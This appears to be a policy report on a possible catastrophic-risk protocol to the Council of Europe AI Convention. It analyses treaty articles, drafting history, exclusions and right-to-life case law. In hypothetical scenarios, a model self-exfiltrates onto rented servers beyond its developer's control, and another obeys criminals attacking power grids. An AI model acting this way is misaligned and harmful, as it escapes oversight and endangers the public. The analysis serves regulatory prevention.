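# A catastrophic-risk protocol to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

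## What the Convention is and what a protocol would add

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a treaty that legally requires the states that join it to keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which its full title also names. The Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg where governments negotiated the Convention, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

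States can add to a treaty like the Convention by writing an additional protocol, a separate treaty that builds on the first. The question is whether a protocol to the Convention could cover catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems, including the risk that people lose control of them, and whether it would be worth having.

### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe dates from 1949 and has 46 member states. It is often confused with the European Union, a separate body whose 27 members all belong to the Council too. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* (Rotenberg, 2025) likens the two to a binary star, each pulling on the other. The EU can pass laws such as the AI Act, which applies to companies across the Union without ratification by national parliaments. The Council of Europe cannot legislate, so its members negotiate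 treaties, its Committee of Ministers (the members' foreign ministers or their deputies) adopts the texts, and each state decides whether to be bound. A state that has only signed is a signatory. It becomes a Party once it has ratified and the treaty is in force for it.

The Council of Europe also has a Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments. PACE explains that it must give an opinion on a draft treaty before the Committee of Ministers adopts it. The opinion does not bind the ministers.

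A framework convention sets out general commitments and leaves much of the detail to national law or to later agreements. Climate is the familiar case. The United Nations' climate convention of 1992 contained broad undertakings, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then gave richer countries numerical targets for their emissions. The United States ratified the first and never ratified the second, which shows the other important feature of an additional protocol: it binds only the states that ratify it, and the rest carry on under the original treaty as before. (An amending protocol is a different thing, since it rewrites the original. The Council of Europe used one in 2018 to modernise its data-protection treaty, Convention 108.)

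### How the Convention came about

Rotenberg, who sat on both committees that prepared the Convention, traces the work back to 2019. The first committee, an expert group called CAHAI, adopted a paper in December 2021 on the possible elements of a legal framework. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) then negotiated the Convention. It met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024, according to Ævarsdóttir's report to PACE on the finished draft, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024).

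Eleven non-member states took part alongside the Council of Europe's 46 members and the EU. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 civil-society and industry representatives were also involved as observers. The report is the drafters' commentary on the treaty, which helps in reading it but is not an authoritative interpretation.

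Ævarsdóttir, who attended as an observer for PACE, complained that only potential Parties could sit in the drafting group, and that this group settled some of the final compromises, particularly on scope, too late for the full committee to analyse or debate them properly. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the states had lowered the concrete level of protection during the negotiations. Anyone who wanted to write stricter duties into a protocol would have to negotiate with many of the same governments.

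The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. It was not yet in force when PACE called for more ratifications in June 2026, and the Council of Europe's AI newsroom had listed no entry into force as of late November.

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) has 36 articles in eight chapters. Chapter I sets out the purpose, a definition of an AI system and the scope, with exceptions for national security, defence and some research. Chapter II contains two general obligations, one on human rights and one on democratic processes and the rule of law. Chapter III lists principles such as transparency, accountability and reliability. Chapter IV covers remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Chapter V, the closest to the subject of this report, is a single article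 that requires each Party (a state bound by the treaty) to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Chapter VI covers implementation, including public consultation and attention to the needs of children. Chapter VII creates the Conference of the Parties, where these states meet, and requires each Party to report to it and to have independent oversight at home. Chapter VIII covers amendment, signature, accession and withdrawal.

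### Frontier AI and what could go wrong

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, a report to PACE, Bergamini (2026) mentions Mythos, a model that Anthropic developed and released only to a limited number of companies and organisations. Mythos appears to be better than people at finding weaknesses in software. Bergamini worries about those who lack access to it and about what a malign actor could do with it.

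Her second worry is closely related to catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or comparable harm to society from one event or a connected series of events. Suppose a criminal group obtains a model of that kind without its safeguards. In January, the group uses it to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs several countries' electricity grids, and the model does what the group asks at every stage. Hospitals switch to generators and then run out of fuel. Homes stay unheated for weeks, and people die in very large numbers.

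Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. For example, a company might be running a new model on its own research computers, months before any release, when the model copies itself onto rented servers elsewhere. The engineers notice and cut off its access, but the copies keep working on machines that nobody at the company can identify. Nobody has died at this point, but it is already a loss of control. Loss of control and catastrophic risk therefore overlap, but a protocol could cover either one without the other. The company in this example was also using the model only internally, where the Convention's carve-out for research becomes awkward.

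None of these three terms appears in the Convention. But the negotiators knew about the debate, since the explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, among the political declarations that inspired them. They also acknowledged that AI would bring challenges they could not yet foresee.

PACE uses a different vocabulary, which would make a poor basis for drafting. Bergamini divides AI into "narrow" systems that perform specific, limited tasks, "general" AI that would match human abilities, and "super" AI that would surpass them, and she puts all current technology in the first group. That is hard to reconcile with models that write software, summarise case law and hold a conversation, or with her own use of an international report on the safety of general-purpose AI. If a protocol's duties on loss of control applied only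 to "super" AI, a company could run the model in the story above for months without being subject to any of them.

### Why attach a protocol to this treaty

Part of the appeal of using the Convention is that it already exists, although a human-rights treaty is not the obvious place for rules on software that escapes human control. Negotiating a new binding treaty takes years, and this one already has an agreed definition of an AI system, a Conference of the Parties and a secretariat to serve it. It is also open to countries outside Europe. The eleven non-member states that helped negotiate it may sign. They include the United States, which together with China hosts most cutting-edge AI development. Once the Convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite other states to join if all existing Parties agree.

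The drafters also recognised in the preamble that "further instruments" may supplement the Convention to address specific issues, and in Article 23 they gave the Parties the task of considering such supplements. When the Committee of Ministers set up the CAI in 2021, it foresaw in the mandate (quoted by Ævarsdóttir) additional binding or non-binding instruments on the application of AI "in specific sectors". A protocol on policing or health care would fit that description, but one on frontier AI would not fit it well, because a general-purpose model belongs to no particular sector. The adopted preamble's reference to "specific issues" leaves more room. It is limited support for a protocol, however, since a preamble does not oblige anyone to write one.

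A protocol would mostly add precision. The Convention's usual formula is that each Party shall "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report says that existing laws may do as well as new ones and that administrative and non-binding measures can count. Chapter V calls for testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". For companies acting on their own account, which include nearly all frontier developers, each Party chooses between applying the Convention's principles and obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". A government could therefore plausibly claim to comply without requiring a developer to test whether its new model can help someone break into a power grid. A protocol could name that test, specify who must run it, and require it before the company uses the model internally.

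The same explanatory report states that the Convention does not intend to regulate AI technologies as such, and that its object and purpose stay within the mandate of the Council of Europe. A protocol would presumably have to respect those limits and treat catastrophic risk as a matter of human rights, democracy or the rule of law, since AI safety in its own right falls outside the mandate. This is easy for the attack on the power grids, because the attack kills people and they have a right to life. It is harder for the model that has escaped onto rented servers and has so far hurt nobody, which is the case that many of those who worry about frontier AI would most want a treaty to cover.

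### Who has proposed one

A limited search found no draft of a catastrophic-risk protocol to the Convention and no official, parliamentary, academic or civil-society proposal for one. The search covered the general web and Council of Europe documents but not preprint archives, news coverage or the publications of individual campaign groups, so it may well have missed a proposal.

The closest thing to official support is PACE's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), the opinion the Assembly adopted a month before the ministers approved the treaty. The Assembly went further than the preamble, saying that the Convention "will need to be supplemented" by other binding or non-binding instruments, either for specific sectors or to develop certain provisions, and it offered to help prepare them. It did not mention catastrophic risk. It also proposed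 eleven amendments to the draft, including an article on health and the environment, protection for whistle-blowers, and a duty to set up mechanisms for banning or suspending certain uses of AI. The adopted treaty contains none of the wording the Assembly proposed for the articles, which suggests its views carry little weight with the governments that would have to negotiate a protocol.

Ævarsdóttir records that critics outside government had other concerns in 2024. Civil-society organisations, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European network of national human rights institutions variously objected to the lighter treatment of private companies, the exemption for national security and the lack of clear prohibitions. The prohibitions they wanted would have covered AI applications that pose unacceptable risks, which could in principle include catastrophic uses. Nobody in her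 account asked for a further treaty to deal with such uses.

By 2026 the Assembly was addressing catastrophic risk directly. PACE's *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 24 June, warns that a "super" AI could escape human control with disastrous consequences. The Assembly asked states to consider red lines for certain technologies and a moratorium on developing super AI, a request unchanged from Bergamini's draft. But it did not connect these measures to the Convention. It urged states to ratify the Convention in one paragraph, raised the moratorium in another, and in a third called on all states to consider a new multilateral body devoted to overseeing AI. If anything, that last proposal favours a route other than a protocol. So does Bergamini's report, which suggests the nuclear treaties as a model for dealing with AI that nobody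 can control. She also cites two public appeals from late 2025, the AI Red Lines Initiative, which wants an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither of the passages she quotes mentions the Council of Europe.

The Council of Europe body now responsible for the Convention is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), a successor to the CAI. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) covers the committee's first meeting, in April, and lists nineteen agenda items, none of which concerns a protocol. The committee spent much of that meeting on HUDERIA, the organisation's methodology for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It adopted two further components of HUDERIA at its second meeting, in October. Members are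 also preparing a study of trends in AI and, after that, a report on the organisation's strategic vision. Either could in theory bring frontier AI onto the agenda, but the interests that members listed in April leaned more towards quantum technologies, neurotechnology and AI companions. The listed interest closest to loss of control was autonomous tools.

A Council of Europe committee of experts is studying the feasibility of a possible legal instrument on foreign disinformation, which is an early step towards a treaty. There is no visible equivalent for catastrophic risk from AI, so the protocol is a possibility to assess rather than a pending text.

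## Whether the human-rights duties already cover catastrophic risk

A protocol would be redundant if the Convention already obliged its Parties to prevent catastrophes. The argument that it does is stronger than it may appear, because nothing in the text excludes a harm for being too large. It would also be strange if a treaty that protects people from a biased hiring tool had no bearing on a system that could kill a million people.

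Under Article 1, the Convention aims to make AI activities "fully consistent with" human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters did not intend any provision to create new human rights or new human-rights obligations. They kept the purpose within the organisation's mandate and wanted Parties to apply their existing obligations to AI. A duty to prevent catastrophe therefore has to come either from the Convention's own rules, such as those on risk assessment and testing, or from the human-rights law behind them, above all the right to life.

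### What comes within the scope

Under Article 3(1), the Council of Europe's treaty covers activities at any stage of an AI system's lifecycle that have "the potential to interfere with" the values the treaty protects. This threshold is low because no one needs to have been harmed yet. Stoyanova quotes a draft from early 2023 that set a higher threshold for public authorities by tying their duty to AI systems "substantially informing decision-making". She reads that phrase as requiring both a causal link and a degree of seriousness, neither of which the adopted Article 3(1) requires. A model that can help someone break into a power grid's software falls within the article before anyone has tried, because it could interfere with the right to life.

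"Lifecycle" is a broad word too. The drafters give eight examples of what it includes, starting with planning and design and ending with retirement, and they explain in the explanatory report that they chose it partly so that the Convention could cover future risks. (The exclusions for national security, defence and research take some of this back.)

The duties apply less clearly to the model that has escaped onto rented servers, because it has hurt nobody. The word "potential" probably covers it, since a copy that nobody can find or switch off, and that is good at breaking into computers, could interfere with several rights. But a government that preferred not to act could reply that almost any capable AI system has the potential to interfere with some right, so the word must have a limit, and the treaty does not set one.

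Two other passages do little to cover catastrophic risk. In the preamble, the states encourage consideration of "wider risks and impacts", including those to human health and the environment, but this encouragement is not binding. Article 5 requires measures that seek to ensure that AI systems "are not used to undermine" democratic institutions. This wording presupposes a user, so it fits a politician who rigs an election with AI much better than a system that acts against the wishes of all its operators.

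### Reliability and human control

Article 12 requires each Party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems. These could include requirements on quality and security throughout the lifecycle. In the explanatory report, the drafters mention robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity and ask developers to treat safety as a core requirement. But as Stoyanova notes, Parties have a duty only to promote reliability, not to ensure it.

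A reliable model can also be unsafe. The model in the attack on the power grids reliably did what the criminals asked at every stage, and a more reliable model would have done more damage. Article 12 applies better to loss of control, since a model that copies itself onto other people's servers is presumably not doing what its developer wants. Even then, a Party could plausibly claim to have met its duty by encouraging companies to follow a technical standard.

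The explanatory report comes closest to addressing loss of control in its commentary on Article 15, which deals with procedural safeguards. It states that, where appropriate, human oversight should guarantee that a system has built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its human operator. Taken alone, this is close to a definition of keeping an AI system under human control.

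The sentence was written for a much narrower setting. Article 15 applies where an AI system significantly affects people's enjoyment of their rights, and the drafters were discussing systems that make or inform decisions about people, such as whether to refuse someone a visa. They wanted a human to be able to review the refusal. The sentence closely follows a recital on high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which also suggests that the drafters were not thinking of a model running on the internet outside human control. The sentence appears only in the commentary, so it is not legally binding.

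The sentence could still be useful to someone drafting a protocol. The negotiators worked on the explanatory report alongside the treaty, so their governments have already accepted the idea in some form. A drafter could move the sentence into an article and drop "where appropriate". The commentary on Article 8, which covers transparency and oversight, similarly lists continuous monitoring of developing capabilities, but only as one of many options, including ethical guidelines and awareness programmes.

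### Risk management under Article 16

Article 16 comes closer than any other provision of the Convention to a general duty to manage dangerous AI. The measures it requires against risk must take account of the severity and probability of potential impacts, so an unlikely event can count if it would be bad enough. The measures must also apply repeatedly through a system's lifecycle and include monitoring and documentation. Testing is required only "where appropriate", but the requirement covers significant modifications as well as first use.

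The explanatory report adds duration and reversibility as very important factors. It also suggests that testing may involve giving independent auditors access to aspects of a system. A government that took all of this seriously could build a decent regime for frontier AI under Article 16, and Article 22 expressly allows it to give people wider protection than the Convention requires.

Article 16 does little to constrain a government that does not take it seriously. The words "where appropriate" let a Party decide that a particular kind of system does not need testing. The drafters also let each Party balance the competing interests in each field, taking into account its own "national agenda for artificial intelligence". A country that wants to lead the world in AI will presumably balance them differently from one that does not.

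The Convention also requires Parties to take account of a system's "context and intended use". This makes sense for a tool that ranks job applicants, because an assessor can look at who uses it and what happens to the people it ranks. But a frontier model has no single intended use, and developers almost never intend a catastrophe. A company may sell a model for writing software, and a criminal may use it to attack a power grid. The phrase does not forbid a Party to consider misuse or escape, and the same article's reference to potential impacts supports considering them. However, the drafters present the phrase as giving Parties flexibility in how they assess risk, so a Party that examined only the advertised uses could argue that it had complied.

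Article 16 also raises a timing problem, because it refers to testing before a developer makes a system "available for first use". If a company's own engineers have been running a model for months, the model may already have escaped by the time the company tests it just before public release.

Article 16(4) has the boldest language. It requires each Party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, each Party decides for itself whether a use is incompatible and whether to ban it or take a milder measure. The duty is to assess, so a Party that considered a ban in good faith and rejected it would have complied.

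The word "uses" is the more serious limitation for frontier AI. A government could satisfy the clause by prohibiting the use of AI to attack power grids, which is already a crime. Many people who worry about loss of control want governments to be able to stop the training of a dangerous model, and training a model is hard to describe as using it. Even the stronger clause that Ævarsdóttir proposed and PACE unsuccessfully put forward referred to "certain uses", so it would probably not have covered training either.

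### What the negotiators removed

Earlier drafts went further. Stoyanova, who found that the states lowered the level of protection as they negotiated, shows what disappeared and when.

The first draft, from June 2022, distinguished significant risks from two levels of unacceptable risk. One level would lead to a full or partial ban if no other measure could mitigate the risk, and the other would lead to a ban directly. The revised draft of early 2023 no longer contained these levels or the procedure through which national supervisory authorities might have had systems banned. In July 2023 the negotiators dropped a clause that applied the Convention to AI activities by public and private actors alike.

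Nobody outside the negotiations can establish why the Convention has no risk levels. When Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the preparatory documents in 2025, it replied that the states' positions were not publicly accessible. She also argues that the lack of risk levels does not necessarily make the Convention weaker than the EU's AI Act, which has them. Exceptions in the Act can allow a system used in a sensitive area such as asylum to avoid the high-risk label. The Convention has no such label, so a system cannot avoid its requirements in this way.

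This is a fair point about asylum, but it offers little reassurance about catastrophic risk. A category of unacceptable risk with a ban attached would have given campaigners and courts a starting point. Its removal may even count against them now, because lawyers can use a treaty's drafts to help interpret an unclear text. A government could cite the deleted levels as evidence that the states considered mandatory bans and decided against them.

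### The choice over private developers

These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For companies acting on their own account, Article 3(1)(b) lets each Party choose between applying Chapters II to VI, which include the articles on reliability and risk management, and taking "other appropriate measures". The Party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Either way, it must address the risks. The explanatory report states that this means more than acknowledging them, but accepts voluntary measures as a way of doing so. A government might therefore try to rely on promises its AI companies have signed.

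*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by Babická, a legal adviser at the human-rights organisation the International Commission of Jurists, and Giacomin, a former intern there, criticises the treaty and the explanatory report for not clarifying what "other appropriate measures" could be. It cites media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to leave out the private sector, which would make the clause a compromise between those states and the ones that wanted full coverage. Stoyanova doubts that the two options differ much in practice, because a Party has wide discretion under both. The choice still matters for the argument about catastrophic risk, because a Party that takes the first option at least has to explain how its approach to developers satisfies Article 16, while one that takes the second can argue that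 Article 16 does not apply to them.

By late October 2026, only three of the 21 signatories had deposited a declaration on private actors with the Council of Europe. Norway's single-sentence declaration applies Chapters II to VI to private actors without qualification. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not name any in its declaration.

The EU's declaration, made when it ratified in May 2026, is the most informative. The EU undertakes to use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. This gives the commitment content, since the Act is detailed and enforceable and has specific rules for large models. But it also ties an international commitment to a law that the EU can amend by itself. The commitment also does not clearly cover a company that is still developing a model, or using one outside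 Europe. If the model in the earlier example escaped from a research centre in California before its release, its developer may have placed nothing on the European market.

Norway's declaration is the broadest of the three, but none of the leading frontier developers is Norwegian. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed without making a declaration, and they can wait until they ratify to make one. If the reports about the negotiations are right, Ukraine's choice is a better guide than Norway's to what several of them would do. The treaty also allows a Party to amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected Parties that started with the weaker option to develop their approach as they regulated the private sector more, but the clause does not prevent a Party from moving in the other direction. A protocol could remove the Parties' choice over how to treat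 frontier developers and keep it for other private actors.

### A loss-of-control scenario under HUDERIA

A Party that applied Chapter V to its developers and told them to assess their models with HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's own method, would be going beyond what the Convention requires. *HUDERIA* describes the method as guidance without legal force, which Parties may use, adapt or ignore. According to the methodology document, it is also not intended as an aid to interpreting the Convention.

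HUDERIA combines a general methodology, which the Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025, with practical tools called COBRA (Context-Based Risk Analysis), which it approved a year later. The Council of Europe (2026) intends the methodology and the tools for companies as well as public bodies. The OECD, which keeps a catalogue of AI policies, lists the stages of COBRA as preliminary scoping, risk factor analysis, stakeholder engagement, detailed assessment and mitigation planning. Assessors then review the results as the system or its surroundings change. They judge harms by concepts standard in human-rights work: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects), probability and reversibility.

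A week before its model escapes, the company plans to let it write and run code overnight on research computers with internet access, without a person approving each step.

At the scoping stage, the model looks harmless because it is a coding assistant for the company's own staff and makes no decisions about anyone's job, benefits or liberty. An assessor used to looking for affected individuals might stop there. If she continues, the risk factors are more worrying, since the model is very good at finding flaws in software and will work unsupervised with a connection to the outside world. At the stakeholder engagement stage, it is unclear whom to consult, because almost anyone's rights could be at risk. In practice she would have to consult outside experts.

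The first criteria in the detailed assessment are easy to apply. The scale of the harm is of the gravest kind, because copies of the model could cause deaths, either acting on their own or used by whoever finds them. Its scope could be millions of people. Reversibility is almost zero once copies are on machines that nobody at the company can identify.

But the assessor also needs a probability, and there is no long record of similar escapes from which to calculate one. Suppose the worst outcome is a million deaths. If she puts its probability at one in a thousand, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and the company should disconnect those computers immediately. If her colleague puts it at one in a billion, the expected toll is a thousandth of a death, and the company might do nothing. The other criteria can't settle which estimate is right, and the company has a reason to prefer the lower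 one because it wants to use the model.

HUDERIA would still do some good here. Because it treats reversibility as a separate consideration, the assessor has a reason not to let one small and doubtful number decide the outcome. The mitigation stage would also prompt someone to ask why the research computers need internet access. But the method mostly helps an assessor who already wants to be careful, and because it is optional guidance, it cannot compel the company to stop.

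### Whether the right to life already requires prevention

The other possible source of a duty is existing human-rights law, which Article 4 of the Convention requires Parties to respect in their handling of AI. For Council of Europe members, this mainly means the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a separate treaty. Article 2 of the ECHR protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must take steps to protect people's lives as well as refrain from taking them. This duty to protect, known as a positive obligation, covers dangers that private actors create. Stoyanova argues that the AI Convention's clause on private actors itself imposes positive obligations, including preventive ones.

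As of 2025, the European Court of Human Rights had not decided a case about harm from an AI system, so the argument that human-rights duties already cover catastrophic AI risk has to rely on analogy with cases such as *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In April 1993, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried the houses below it, killing 39 people, including nine of the applicant's relatives. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier. The Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. It held that states must regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private, through rules such as those on licensing, security and supervision.

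This extends easily to a company that trains dangerous models. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, many governments acknowledged that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", so it would be hard for them to claim later that they had not been warned.

In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), the Court found a violation of the right to life even though it was difficult to prove that pollution had made any particular person ill. For decades, criminal groups and others had illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in a part of Campania where about 2.9 million people live. The Court held that a serious, genuine and ascertainable risk was enough, and that Italy could not use scientific uncertainty about the pollution's precise effects to excuse its slow response.

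*KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024) concerned climate change, and of the three cases it is the closest to catastrophic risk in scale. An association of older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about emissions. The Court agreed, and criticised Switzerland for failing to quantify a national limit on them. It found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life, and left the right to life undecided while observing that the principles largely overlap. The Court therefore recognised a duty to protect people from a harm that is global, has innumerable causes and will occur mostly in the future. It also rejected the defence that one country's contribution is too small to matter, which a state with a single frontier developer might otherwise raise.

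Together, these judgments support a respectable argument that a European state hosting a frontier developer is already obliged to have binding rules on what the company does, even if nobody can prove that a catastrophe is coming.

### Objections to relying on the right to life

A government would first answer that the danger is too speculative. As Stoyanova explains, the Court considers what the state knew or ought to have known, whether its failure was causally connected to the harm, and whether it was reasonable to expect it to act. A risk, or even a death, is not enough by itself for the Court to find a breach. A state that could have foreseen and prevented a harm may still not be in breach if the necessary measures would have conflicted with other legitimate interests. The Turkish authorities had an expert report about that particular rubbish tip, the waste in Campania was already in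 the ground, and there is a scientific consensus on climate change, whereas experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is.

This seems a good answer to the claim that the right to life requires a ban on training the most capable models, but it is a much weaker answer to the claim that it requires testing. The Court also considers what the state ought to have known, so a state that has never required developers to look for dangerous capabilities cannot reasonably plead ignorance of them.

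The lack of an identifiable victim mainly affects who can sue. Nobody could have named in advance the people who would die in the Istanbul explosion, but the Court still held Turkey responsible. However, an applicant in Strasbourg normally has to be a victim of the violation, and the Court does not hear complaints on behalf of the public at large. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, four individual women failed this test and only their association was allowed to bring a complaint. The Court tied its reasons for allowing this to the special features of climate change, and in *Cannavacciuolo* it declined to extend them to associations concerned about waste. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe is in the same position as nearly everyone else, so she would probably fail the test too. After a catastrophe there would be many victims, but a judgment would be of little use to them, and it could take years, as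 in *Öneryıldız*, where it came eleven years after the explosion.

The ECHR also leaves a gap for harm abroad. States owe ECHR obligations to people within their jurisdiction, which usually means on their territory. In *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal*, decided on the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court refused to let young people in Portugal bring claims against some thirty other states over those states' emissions. By the same reasoning, a Londoner could complain that the United Kingdom had failed to regulate a developer in London, but the family of someone the developer's model killed in Nairobi probably could not. Rules that protect the Londoner would often protect people in Nairobi too. The gap is more worrying when the developer is in a country that owes the Londoner nothing under the ECHR.

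This is the situation with the Convention's non-European signatories, which include the United States, Canada and Japan. The Strasbourg Court has no jurisdiction over them, and Article 4 does not change that, because it refers only to the international law "applicable" to each Party and to its domestic law. The explanatory report lists other relevant treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and which also protects the right to life. In General Comment No. 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted that right as requiring states to protect people against foreseeable threats from private actors. But the Committee's interpretations are not binding, and in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence.

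The right to life is therefore a weak basis for a duty on the American government, which has jurisdiction over some of the most important developers. A protocol could state the duty explicitly, and it would then bind any country that ratified it, however that country's courts or the European Court of Human Rights interpreted the right to life.

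## What the national security, defence and research exclusions leave out

Article 3 of the Convention wholly or partly excludes three kinds of activity: work that protects national security, national defence, and research on systems that have not been released. An intelligence agency's hacking model, an army's targeting software, and the model in the earlier example, which escaped months before its release, could each be excluded. If a protocol copied Article 3 unchanged, its duty to prevent catastrophe might not apply to these systems.

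### How the wording differs

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but it may choose to do so, for example by applying the Convention to its intelligence services. The exemption comes with an "understanding" that these activities comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the exemption applies regardless of the type of entity carrying out the activity, so it can also cover a private company working for an intelligence agency.

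The research exclusion in Article 3(3) gives a Party no such choice. The Convention "shall not apply" to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless developers carry out testing or similar activities in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two provisions still apply to all research. Article 13 calls on Parties to enable supervised environments for testing, and under Article 25(2) Parties exchange information about risks, including those that arise in research.

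Article 3(4) unconditionally excludes matters relating to national defence from the Convention. The drafters say they took this wording from Article 1(d) of the Statute of the Council of Europe, the organisation's founding treaty.

The national security exemption and the research exclusion exist only because the negotiating states wanted them in this treaty, so a group of states can agree in a protocol not to rely on them. They can't do the same with the limit on defence, because the Council of Europe's Statute restricts what the organisation itself may deal with. They could make a treaty on military AI outside the Council of Europe, or they could amend the Statute. An amendment would need ratification by two thirds of the members (31 of the 46), and governments seem very unlikely to reopen their founding treaty for this.

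### How one exclusion became three

The negotiations began with the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the committee's chair proposed in June of that year. It excluded only AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense". It expressly covered research, which states would have had to ensure was compatible with the core values of democratic societies. National security appeared only as one of several grounds for restricting a few procedural rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision, and any restriction had to be necessary and proportionate.

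The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes some of the reactions. Japan asked what "national defense" meant compared with the broader "national security". It also doubted that anyone could sharply separate intended applications at the design stage, because AI is generally dual-use (suitable for civilian and military or security purposes). Sweden asked why research appeared in some paragraphs and not in others, but this was not a request for an exemption.

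The International Commission of Jurists wanted the states to delete the defence exclusion, arguing that technology developed purely for the military often has civilian uses later. ALLAI is a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. It accepted that defence was outside the Council of Europe's mandate, but asked the states to acknowledge the danger of an AI arms race and commit to further binding agreements on it. The adopted treaty contains no such commitment.

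The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated January, kept the defence exclusion. Six months later, the scope article in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) excluded research and no longer mentioned defence. The draft mentioned security and defence only in the chapter on principles, which let states make the exceptions that their domestic law and international obligations already permitted.

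The chair had drafted these passages with the secretariat, and according to a disclaimer on the draft, the committee had not yet discussed them. They therefore don't show that governments had agreed to let the treaty cover defence. The July text added a research exclusion, but it also required each Party to provide a controlled environment, supervised by its authorities, for testing AI systems in research. The adopted Article 13 only calls on Parties to enable such environments "as appropriate".

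The committee's draft of 18 December 2023 contained four versions of a security clause. The strictest would have let a state restrict the treaty's application only where an activity was necessary to protect "essential" national security interests. The loosest would have allowed any measures that the state itself "determines are necessary".

The adopted text is closest to a version called Option A, which also began with "shall not be required", but it is looser. Option A covered systems that had to protect essential interests, whereas Article 3(2) covers activities "related to" the protection of any national security interests. The change that may matter most is that Option A applied "if" the activities complied with international law, and the adopted text replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". A state whose intelligence programme violated human rights would arguably have lost the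 exemption under Option A, because compliance was a condition. Under the adopted text, it could admit that it had broken a human-rights treaty and still argue that the AI Convention did not apply.

The adopted research exclusion is broader than the July wording in one respect and narrower in another. The July wording, which remained an option in December, made an exception for systems "tested or otherwise used" in risky ways. The adopted exception covers only testing and similar activities, not use alone. However, the July wording would also have excluded research on released systems, while the adopted exclusion ends once a system is available for use. One alternative in the December draft would have put research explicitly within scope.

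The options are unattributed and, as Stoyanova found, the states' positions are not public, so it is hard to establish who pressed for what. Babická and Giacomin report that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, in line with the EU's AI Act. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites the news site Euractiv, which reported that the United States had asked for a closed drafting group so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded the proposal in the minutes as if the committee had agreed to it.

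*The CoE Convention on AI*, an article from the advocacy organisation Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), shares Ævarsdóttir's objection to the closed group. None of this shows that the United States wrote the national security exemption, because a government's wish for privacy is not evidence of what it asked for in private.

### The case against a blanket security exemption

CINGO, the conference of international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, argued against a blanket exemption during the negotiations. Its paper *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* starts from the ECHR, which allows certain rights to be restricted for national security only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. National courts have some latitude in how they apply this test, but they must apply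 it. A blanket exemption would let governments avoid it.

The ECHR already applies to intelligence agencies, but the exemption still matters because, as CINGO pointed out, states that the ECHR does not bind would probably ratify the treaty too. CINGO therefore proposed either not mentioning national security in the treaty, so that each country's courts would weigh it under existing human-rights law, or mentioning it only as a ground for restrictions that must pass the usual test.

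The states did neither, although the explanatory report repeats much of the test. It says security activities that interfere with human rights must be provided for by law and must be necessary and proportionate, insofar as a state's existing obligations require this. For a country outside the ECHR, the requirement is therefore only as strong as the other treaties it has joined.

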